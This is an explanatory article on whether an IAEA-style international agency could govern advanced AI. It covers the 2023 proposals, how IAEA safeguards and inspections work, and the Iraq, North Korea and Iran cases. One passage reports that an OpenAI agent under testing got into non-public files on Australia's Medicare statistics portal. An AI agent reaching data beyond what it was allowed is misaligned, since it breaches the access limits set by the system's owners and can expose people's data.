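# Could an international agency govern advanced AI? The IAEA model and why multilateral bodies collapse

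## What is being proposed, and where did the idea come from?

Since 2023, politicians, AI companies and researchers have proposed that states create an international agency for advanced artificial intelligence. Their usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian uses of nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Supporters want an AI agency to know who is building the most capable AI systems, check that the builders follow safety rules and, in some proposals, stop those who do not.

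Such an agency would normally be an intergovernmental organisation, a body that three or more states create by agreement. It has a permanent staff, called the secretariat, and its member states meet regularly to decide what it should do. The World Health Organization is one example. The G7, a group of rich democracies, does not meet the definition because it has no permanent secretariat, though many writers count it as an international institution in a looser sense.

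Most such organisations admit only states as full members. This matters more for AI than for most subjects, because private companies build the leading systems. Companies do not sign the founding treaty, and inspectors can enter a company's premises only if the company or its government agrees. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank in Washington, expected AI governance to combine intergovernmental bodies with others that also include companies and civil society groups.

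*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses "advanced AI" to mean systems that are highly capable and general purpose. The term covers whichever general-purpose systems are best at a given time, along with the more capable ones their developers are trying to build. "Compute" is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Regulators are interested in compute because large amounts of it require specialised chips, big buildings and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can measure more easily than a model's capabilities.

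### Why national rules might not be enough

Any government can regulate the AI companies on its own territory, but an AI system may cause harm in another country. Ho and colleagues point to models that could help someone make a dangerous chemical or a cyberweapon for use anywhere in the world. In September 2026, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) from the American company OpenAI had got into non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A government review later found that the agent had not reached any sensitive personal data. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, this happened during testing, before the system reached customers, so an Australian law on AI products sold in Australia would not have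 covered it. Rules on how an American company tests its systems might have prevented it, but Australians have no vote on those rules.

Governments also have reasons to regulate their own companies lightly. Ho and colleagues expect the geopolitical rewards of leading in AI to discourage states from regulating it adequately, and they noted in 2023 that opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (quoted in Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). A government might hesitate to act cautiously alone even if it would prefer that every country did so.

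A company may also leave a country that regulates it strictly. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman have proposed an international board that would, among other tasks, stop technology firms from "hiding behind corporate domiciles" by choosing a legal home where the rules are light. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos describe the idea in *International AI Institutions*, the Institute for Law & AI's September 2023 survey of such proposals.

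This last worry is less serious for large markets, which can set conditions for everyone who sells there, wherever the seller has its headquarters. Companies sometimes find it easier to follow the strictest rules everywhere. Maas and Villalobos mention the "Brussels Effect", the spread of European Union rules beyond Europe, as one example. Small countries have less bargaining power. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants buyers to have the power to shut off a model in an emergency as a condition of sale. But Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so an AI company would have little reason to agree.

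States could govern AI internationally without creating a new agency, either by applying existing international law or by extending the work of existing bodies. Maas and Villalobos warn that governments have in recent years favoured both options over founding new organisations.

### Five different jobs

People use "govern" to mean at least five different jobs that an international body might do, and each would affect a company training a new model differently.

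| Job | What it could mean for the company | Existing body with a comparable role |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | A public report on the risks of models like its own, which it may ignore | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Set standards | Written tests and safety practices, which bind it if its government makes them law | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
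| Verify compliance | Audits, inspectors or monitoring of its data centres | IAEA |
| Enforce rules | An order to stop, the loss of chips or markets, or sanctions on its country | UN Security Council |
| Share benefits or research | Requests to contribute models, money or staff to common projects | Gavi (vaccines), CERN (particle physics) |

Scientific assessment requires the least from governments. The IPCC's motto is that its work should be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". But an AI version might face more difficulty than the IPCC did. Maas and Villalobos cite the objections that the IPCC followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments, and that researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get the data they need. Climate scientists do not depend in the same way on a few companies for access to what they study.

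A standard-setter goes a step further and defines safe practice, but it still leaves the decision to national authorities. In aviation, for example, ICAO's member states write common rules and each country's regulator applies them. For AI, Ho and colleagues doubt whether an international body could revise its standards fast enough to keep up with the technology. Politics also limits this approach. Maas and Villalobos cite research by von Ingersleben, who found that Chinese and American experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones.

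Verification and enforcement are easy to confuse. Verification establishes whether, for example, a company trained a model larger than the rules allow, and enforcement is the response to a violation. An agency could detect every violation and still have no way to punish any of them, but Maas and Villalobos put inspections, bans and export controls in a single category. Ho and colleagues list eight functions for international bodies, including audits, licences and control over inputs such as chips, but they don't list punishing a state that breaks the rules as a separate function. The closest thing to a penalty on their list is refusing a licence or chips.

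Sharing benefits seems the most benign of the five, and Ho and colleagues suggest that access to advanced systems could persuade states to join a regime that also restricts them. But general-purpose systems have harmful uses as well as good ones, so a body that gives powerful models to countries without them may also spread the capabilities that another part of the regime is trying to contain.

If a climate-style panel succeeded, we would still know little about whether inspectors could do their work, or who would act on the findings of a good inspectorate. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found that several bodies were already working to build scientific and political agreement and that some early standards existed, but that there was little oversight or certification.

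### The proposal of 2023

Scholars and governments had suggested international AI bodies for years before the idea became widely known. In 2013 Grant Wilson proposed a treaty on emerging technologies, under which a group of experts would judge when research had become dangerous enough for states to regulate or suspend it. In 2018 France and Canada planned an AI body modelled on the IPCC, which became the looser Global Partnership on AI. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman was already using the IAEA as a model in 2021.

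The comparison with the IAEA became prominent on 22 May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*. In it, three of the company's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning future systems far more capable than even a human-level general AI. The agency they proposed would mostly do verification, by inspecting systems, requiring audits and testing whether developers met safety standards, but it would also have some power to limit how widely developers deployed a system and to set security requirements.

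The agency they proposed would deal only with projects above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence and face no audit, and each country would decide for itself on matters such as what an AI may say. Before the agency existed, the three suggested, companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then write it into their own rules. They thought tracking compute and energy use gave some hope of making the scheme work.

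The statement gives no figure for the threshold, no list of states whose membership would be essential, and no account of what would happen to a country that refused. The threshold is also hard to set. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. On that trend, matching a model that cost $100 million in compute to train in 2023 would cost about $1 million in 2027, so a threshold defined by compute would have to keep falling to cover equally capable models.

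The three probably turned to a nuclear precedent because nuclear technology and AI both have peaceful and dangerous uses, both may threaten whole societies, and great powers compete over both. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) later reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, and found that nuclear models dominate among proposals concerned with catastrophe and international security.

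António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea within weeks. In *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, delivered on 12 June, Guterres (2023) said that the loudest alarms about AI were coming from its own developers. He told reporters that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, but added that "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations", as TRT World reported. That condition matters because a Secretary-General can appoint advisers and convene meetings, but cannot give anyone the right to enter a laboratory in California or Beijing.

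The idea quickly drew objections. TIME reported in September 2023 that some experts doubted the United States and China would let foreign inspectors into their best laboratories over risks that had not yet materialised. It also reported that Russia had already told the Security Council it opposed supranational oversight of AI.

Guterres used his own authority to set up an advisory body of experts. Its terms of reference allowed it to recommend the functions, form and timetable of a new agency. A Finnish official complained to TIME that this was hasty, since nobody had yet established that existing UN bodies could not do the work. Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, told the magazine that a UN summit in September 2024 "would be the right moment for this agency to be created". Two years after that summit, more than 30 countries were still calling on states to explore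 whether a new AI institution was needed, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, a newsletter on international cooperation.

### Similar names, different institutions

Proposals for an "international AI agency" differ widely, and their similar names make them easy to confuse. Maas and Villalobos counted 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's International AI Organisation would sit in a neutral country, host discussions and write non-binding standards. Trager and colleagues gave nearly the same name to a body that would certify whole countries, with trade barriers against those that fell short. Marcus and Reuel's International Agency for AI would bring experts together and develop technical tools. Guest's International Agency for Artificial Intelligence would inspect sites and use mechanisms built into chips to check what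 the chips are doing. Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency would enforce a few red lines, above all against turning AI into a weapon. Guest's and Chesterman's agencies share the abbreviation IAIA with a proposed International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which would create no agency and is meant to stop military AI systems from accidentally escalating a conflict.

The proposed bodies differ even more in power. Mulgan and colleagues want an observatory that would keep a database of AI incidents and publish a yearly report. Miotti wants a single international consortium to run the world's only facility for advanced AI, with a moratorium on everyone else's systems above a compute limit. Turchin and colleagues describe an AI-control agency that would amount to a world government for this one purpose. The total of 49 is generous because Maas and Villalobos count informal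 groupings of states as institutions, but the bodies that met a stricter definition would still have very little in common.

The phrase "an IAEA for AI" is also imprecise. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, have cited the IAEA as a model both for a safety agency and for an institution that would share AI's benefits with poorer countries. Both comparisons have some basis, because the IAEA promotes nuclear technology as well as policing it. Stewart, another writer in the survey, would copy the IAEA's advisory missions rather than its inspections, because he thinks AI systems don't lend themselves to control by inspection. On the advisory missions, outside experts assess how well prepared a country's regulators are.

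By December 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had also raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), and several European ministers were calling for a global safety agreement (UA.News, *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*). No worldwide body appears to have the power to inspect an AI developer. On 23 November, Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions on a framework with independent oversight of advanced models (allAfrica). Developers' binding duties come from national or regional law, such as the European Union's AI Act.

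## How does the IAEA work?

The IAEA began as a plan for sharing nuclear technology, and countries had to accept inspection in return for help. President Dwight Eisenhower put the plan to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. He suggested that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would guard it and share it out for electricity, medicine and farming. The Soviet Union had rejected an earlier American scheme, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put the most dangerous nuclear activities under international ownership. Eisenhower's plan asked for much less, since the powers would keep their weapons and factories and the agency would control only what they chose to give it.

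Sharing nuclear technology is risky because civilian and military programmes use the same materials. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise that share. Uranium enriched to a few per cent can fuel a power station, but the same kind of plant can also make highly enriched uranium, which contains 20% or more uranium-235. Uranium at the upper end of that range can be used in weapons. Reactors also produce plutonium, which a state can separate from the spent fuel to make a bomb.

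The agency's founding treaty, the Statute, opened for signature on 26 October 1956. It took effect in July 1957, once it had the required 18 ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Under the IAEA's Statute, a government that wants help with a civilian project applies to the agency and explains the project's purpose. The agency's governing board considers whether the project is useful and safe, and whether the country could get what it needs elsewhere. If the board approves, the government signs an agreement promising not to use the help for any military purpose and accepting safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks on nuclear material. Inspectors may then examine the plant's design and operating records, and they have access "at all times to all places and data" they need. If the government breaks its promise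 and does not correct the breach, the agency can stop the help and take back the materials.

Few countries built their nuclear industries with material supplied by the IAEA. Its Statute has detailed rules for depots where the agency would store nuclear material, but the United States and other suppliers mostly preferred to deal directly with their customers. The IAEA has run its own fuel bank only since 2019, in Kazakhstan, as a last resort for countries whose normal supply fails.

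The IAEA's inspections today rest mainly on requests from states. Its Statute allows the agency to apply safeguards to a deal between other parties if they ask, or to any of a state's own nuclear activities if that state asks. States make these requests by signing separate safeguards agreements. Joining the IAEA does not by itself open a country's plants to inspectors.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

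Inspection became common because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states. Every other state that joins promises to accept IAEA safeguards and not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, these states keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and all members, including the five, commit to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

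Inspection duties are unequal. A non-nuclear state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a comprehensive agreement covering all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The treaty's five recognized nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though each has volunteered a list of plants that the IAEA may choose to inspect. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspection only of particular items. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, 182 of which had comprehensive agreements.

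| Type of agreement | Which states | What the IAEA tries to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 182 states without nuclear weapons under the NPT | Diversion of declared material, and any material or activity that the state has hidden |
| Voluntary offer | The five nuclear-weapon states | Removal of material from the plants the IAEA has selected, unless the agreement allows it |
| Item-specific | India, Israel and Pakistan | Diversion of the listed material, or misuse of the listed plants and equipment |

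Inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot show that a country has no weapons programme, since all five openly have one. The United States and the United Kingdom first announced in 1967 that they would accept inspections, largely to answer the complaint that inspections would burden only their commercial competitors. The offers partly addressed that complaint, but they left in place the larger inequality between the five and the states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA has no role in checking whether the five are negotiating towards disarmament.

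Comprehensive agreements also have an exception for military uses that the treaty does not ban, such as fuelling nuclear-powered submarines. After making an arrangement with the IAEA, a state can take material out of normal safeguards while using it this way. No state used the exception in the treaty's first half-century, but Australia and Brazil now plan to operate nuclear-powered submarines. In June, the EU (2026) told the IAEA's board that the agency was still discussing the arrangements with the states involved.

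### Who runs the agency

The Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, holds most of the power. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has none of the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. In practice this fills 13 seats, and the Board can designate the same states year after year. The agency's full membership elects the other 22 under regional quotas. Elected members serve for two years and cannot immediately stand again for the same kind of seat.

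The IAEA Statute does not state that the Board of Governors has 35 members. Laura Rockwood of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation told delegates in 2025 that the number has to be worked out from the rules and from practice, and that informal understandings between governments have shaped the designation of members.

These rules give the leading nuclear powers near-permanent seats but no veto. Each Board member has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions, including whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. allAfrica's *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member* (2026) reports that Angola won a seat for 2026–2028. Angola has no nuclear power stations, but its vote counts as much as that of the United States.

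This arrangement is hard to change. An amendment to the Statute needs a two-thirds vote and then formal acceptance by two-thirds of all members. In 1999 governments approved an amendment to enlarge the Board to 43 seats, but more than 25 years later, too few had formally accepted it for it to take effect.

All members meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. There were 182 members in September 2026, after Timor-Leste joined. The Conference admits new members and approves the budget but cannot rewrite it. If it disagrees, it sends the draft back to the Board with recommendations.

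Rafael Grossi, the Director General since 2019, heads a secretariat of roughly 2,500 people. The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the Conference's approval, and has authority over the office. But the Statute forbids the Director General and the staff to take instructions from any government, and members promise not to try to influence them. The staff also must not disclose any industrial secrets they learn on the job.

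The IAEA gets its money mainly from compulsory contributions, which members pay on a scale modelled on the UN's. Under *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, this regular budget does not grow in nominal terms, so inflation will reduce what it can buy. Some activities have no regular funding and depend on voluntary donations. Meanwhile, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards keeps growing, and the head of the safeguards department expects the workload to grow with it.

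Many members also pay late. According to the EU, €124.2 million in regular contributions was outstanding in the 2025 accounts, nearly a third of the total billed that year. The agency cannot force members to pay, but a member that falls two years behind loses its vote unless the Conference accepts that the member could not avoid falling behind.

The IAEA's powers over a state that breaks the rules are similarly limited. Inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds a violation, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the case to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Board can also suspend the agency's help and ask for its materials back, and the General Conference can suspend the state's membership rights.

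These penalties made sense for an agency that expected to supply most of the world's nuclear material, but a state that built its own plants has much less to lose. Economic sanctions or military force would have to come from the Security Council or from governments acting on their own, as they did with Iraq, North Korea and Iran. The five nuclear-weapon states are also the permanent members of the Security Council, so any of them can veto penalties on itself or an ally.

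### Checking the accounts

Safeguards work like a financial audit of nuclear material. The state declares what it has, keeps accounts, and lets inspectors compare the accounts with what is physically there.

A state with a comprehensive agreement has to start declaring a nuclear facility to the IAEA as soon as it decides to build one, giving preliminary information first and more detail as the design develops. Inspectors later visit to check that the builders followed the plans. They also use the plans to decide where to take measurements and to identify where someone might be able to remove material.

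The operator then records all the material that enters or leaves, and the state sends reports to the IAEA. Every so often the operator measures the whole stock, and the inspectors check a simple sum:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

At a power station, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should normally be zero, because the fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count. Material is harder to track at a plant that handles powders and liquids, because some of it sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant processes 800 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%. The error is 8 kg, which the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb. Inspectors could not distinguish a theft of that size from measurement error using the accounts alone.

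Seals and cameras help cover the time between inspections. If an inspector measures a container and seals it, nobody needs to measure it again as long as the seal is intact. The seal shows whether someone has opened the container, though it doesn't stop them from doing so. Cameras can record whether anyone has moved spent fuel from a storage pond. They also make some tricks harder. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists several ways a state might hide a diversion, such as falsifying records, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors have gone.

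On a routine inspection, inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items, check seals and measure some of the material. They may also take samples for laboratory analysis. Some visits come at short notice and at random times. Under a comprehensive agreement, routine inspectors can normally go only to agreed points within a plant, even though the Statute refers to access to "all places".

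The IAEA can ask for extra access through a special inspection if it believes a state's information and explanations are not enough. This requires the state's agreement, though the Board can demand access in an urgent case. The agency has very rarely used this power, and North Korea refused such a demand in 1993.

According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities that year at more than 1,300 sites. That averages only two or three per site, so the system depends heavily on the accounts, the equipment and a careful choice of what to check.

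### How much material, and how soon?

The IAEA plans inspections using a unit called the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich it further. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture.

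Inspectors also need to detect diversion in time. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that its goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. The traditional goals for other materials are one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These goals broadly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. The agency estimates that time at one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

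However, the estimate is only seven to ten days for material that is already metal, so a state could finish the parts before a monthly check found anything missing. This is a worst case, because the estimate assumes that the state has built and tested all the facilities it needs, and it leaves out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. Even so, an inspectorate can meet its own goal and still give governments very little warning.

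Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they choose items at random. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A store holds 100 sealed cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each. The state secretly takes 8 cans, one significant quantity, and leaves identical-looking dummies, so counting the cans reveals nothing. Inspectors pick 25 cans at random and measure them, and a measurement always exposes a dummy. The chance that they find at least one is

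*P = 1 − C(92, 25) / C(100, 25) ≈ 0.91*

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all 25 cans come from the 92 genuine ones. It works out at about 9%, so inspectors who measure a quarter of the store have a 91% chance of catching the theft.

The result depends on how the state cheats. It could instead take 80 grams from each of the 100 cans, which also adds up to 8 kg. Every can the inspectors pick would then be short by only 8%, which a quick measurement might miss. So inspectors combine rough checks on many items with precise checks on a few.

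It also depends on the significant quantity being right. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. That would make the significant quantity of plutonium roughly 1 kg, which is one can in the example. With one dummy in the store, the chance of finding it in a sample of 25 is 25%, and the inspectors would have to measure 91 cans to get back to 91%. The IAEA has kept its figures, and a large cut would mean much more inspection work on a budget that is not growing.

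### Looking for what a state has not declared

An audit of declared material cannot find a secret plant. Comprehensive agreements always covered undeclared material in principle, but for two decades the IAEA concentrated on the sites that states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while its declared material was under safeguards.

In 1993 the agency began looking for ways to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. It could use some methods under the existing agreements, including wiping surfaces in a plant and testing the dust for enriched uranium. Others needed new legal powers. In 1997 the Board approved a model agreement that grants these powers, the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose whether to sign.

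A state with an Additional Protocol reports on its whole nuclear industry, not only its nuclear material. It has to tell the IAEA about uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit other places to check that the declaration is complete. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. The state can limit what they see to protect commercial secrets, but it still has to let them complete the check.

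The agency now combines all its information, including satellite images and published research, into an assessment of each country. It works out how that country could get material for a bomb and plans its inspections around those routes. Russia and some other states objected in the early 2010s that treating countries differently could let politics influence the inspections. The IAEA replies that it uses a fixed list of objective factors, such as what plants a country has and how well its accounting system works. But the list includes how well the country cooperates, and observers could reasonably disagree about that.

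### The yearly conclusion

Each year the secretariat gives the Board its conclusions on the states under safeguards. For a state with a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol, it normally concludes only that the *declared* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has an Additional Protocol, the IAEA may draw the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material in the country stayed in peaceful use.

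Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements in 2024, 137 had Additional Protocols and 75 had the broader conclusion. According to the EU's June statement, the number with the broader conclusion was still 75 for 2025, and the IAEA was still evaluating another 63 states. The broader conclusion means that the IAEA looked at all the information it had and found no sign of diversion or hidden activities. This is not proof, and the agency accepts that it cannot give absolute assurance.

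The IAEA may be unable to reach a conclusion about a state even when it does not suspect that state of wrongdoing. In 2025, it could not reach the broader conclusion for Ukraine because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some of its nuclear material, but it found no sign of a proliferation problem there. By contrast, the agency said the Iranian government's lack of cooperation had prevented it from verifying highly enriched uranium that Iran had earlier declared.

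In 2024 the agency drew no conclusion for 15 of its 190 states. These countries have little or no nuclear material, and most people would not think of them as nuclear risks. They signed a simplified protocol, dating from 1974, that suspends most of the usual checks. The Board revised the protocol in 2005, but the IAEA cannot impose the new version without each government's agreement. After waiting almost twenty years for these governments to agree, the IAEA (2025) told members that it could no longer vouch for these countries.

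## What happens when a state cheats, refuses inspectors or leaves?

It does little harm if the IAEA cannot vouch for a country with almost no nuclear material. A few governments have caused more serious problems by building secret plants, shutting out inspectors or leaving the NPT. The system can fail either because inspectors don't detect a breach or because nobody is willing or able to stop it once they do.

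### Iraq: the programme that inspectors missed

Iraq belonged to the NPT throughout its attempt to build a bomb. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began secretly developing ways to enrich uranium. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad that IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year. The inspectors checked the reactor fuel Iraq had declared there, found all of it, and did not go into the neighbouring buildings.

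The programme stayed hidden for about nine years, until Iraq lost the Gulf War. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to make a single bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors came in November and correctly reported that the fuel was still there. Allied bombing stopped the project in January 1991.

The Security Council then gave the IAEA much stronger powers in Iraq than it has under an ordinary safeguards agreement. Inspectors could go anywhere at any time, and could destroy or remove what they found. Iraq still resisted. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away. In September, officials held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they would not give up documents about the weapons programme. By early 1994 the agency had dismantled the programme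 and removed the last material that Iraq could have used in a weapon.

The failure before 1991 led to the Additional Protocol and the other methods the IAEA now uses to look for secret plants. In 1992 the Board also confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites, and the agency became more willing to use intelligence from governments.

Inspectors did much better in Iraq the second time, but their findings did not prevent an invasion. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Director General, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991.

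### North Korea: detected early, armed anyway

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990. Inspectors took samples to check this. One form of plutonium decays steadily into americium, so the amount of americium shows how long ago North Korea separated the plutonium. The samples pointed to separation on at least three occasions, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had declared.

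The inspectors found this discrepancy within a few months. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites where American satellite images suggested that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider leaving but imposed no penalty.

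The NPT's withdrawal clause lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain its reasons to the other members and the Security Council, but it does not need their approval. North Korea gave notice, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice ran out, after talks with the United States. Under a 1994 deal between the two governments, North Korea froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

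The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. The other members have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

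North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, almost four years after it expelled the inspectors. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test. North Korea has since carried out five more tests, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

### Iran: from a secret programme to the 2015 deal

Outsiders exposed Iran's secret programme too. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, recounts how an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed undeclared nuclear sites in 2002. Inspectors then visited and established that Iran had hidden enrichment research since the 1980s.

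The response was slow but, for a while, effective. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the Council first told Iran to halt certain activities, then passed a series of sanctions when Iran did not comply. Russia and China voted for those sanctions. After negotiations, Iran agreed in 2015 to limit enrichment to 3.67% and accept wider inspections if sanctions were lifted in return.

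The Washington Institute, an American think tank, describes the years when the United States was in the Iran nuclear deal as the only period with a clear, documented record of Iranian compliance. The IAEA could not prevent President Trump from taking the United States out of the deal in May 2018, when he also reimposed American sanctions. Iran at first kept to the limits, as IAEA inspections confirmed, and then began to exceed them. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* records that in February 2021 Iran also stopped the extra monitoring that the deal had required.

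### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) reports that by May 2025 the IAEA had admitted it had lost "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of the state of Iran's programme. On 12 June the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. The finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites. The agency had spent years investigating them and linked them to work Iran did until the early 2000s. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States soon joined in.

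Iran accused the IAEA of helping the attackers. Grossi rejected this, saying "no one can believe" a report from the agency would trigger military action (Massoud, 2025, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*). The timing of Israel's attack made the accusation easier to believe, whatever Israel's reasons were, and other governments that face a critical finding may remember it.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants and left the IAEA unable to say where the enriched uranium was. Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kg per bomb if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes that more than 200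 kg remains at one site but has not been able to check.

Inspectors have also never seen Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or condition.

After the attacks, Iran passed a law barring inspectors from its nuclear facilities. That September, it signed an agreement in Cairo with the IAEA (2025) on how inspections could resume, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. A new war began on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear facilities. According to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026), Grossi suggested in June that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites as part of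 an interim agreement between the United States and Iran. Iran said the visits would happen only after a final agreement.

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) argued that the Board had given Iran more than a year to cooperate and had received less access in return. Iran's ambassador replied that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". In AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block any penalty.

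Grossi addressed the Council in October. Russia and China voted against putting the subject on the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, but the veto does not apply to procedural votes, so the meeting went ahead. The Council had punished Iran in 2006 but now had little prospect of doing so again, although the inspectors knew much less about Iran's uranium than in 2006 and had more reason to worry.

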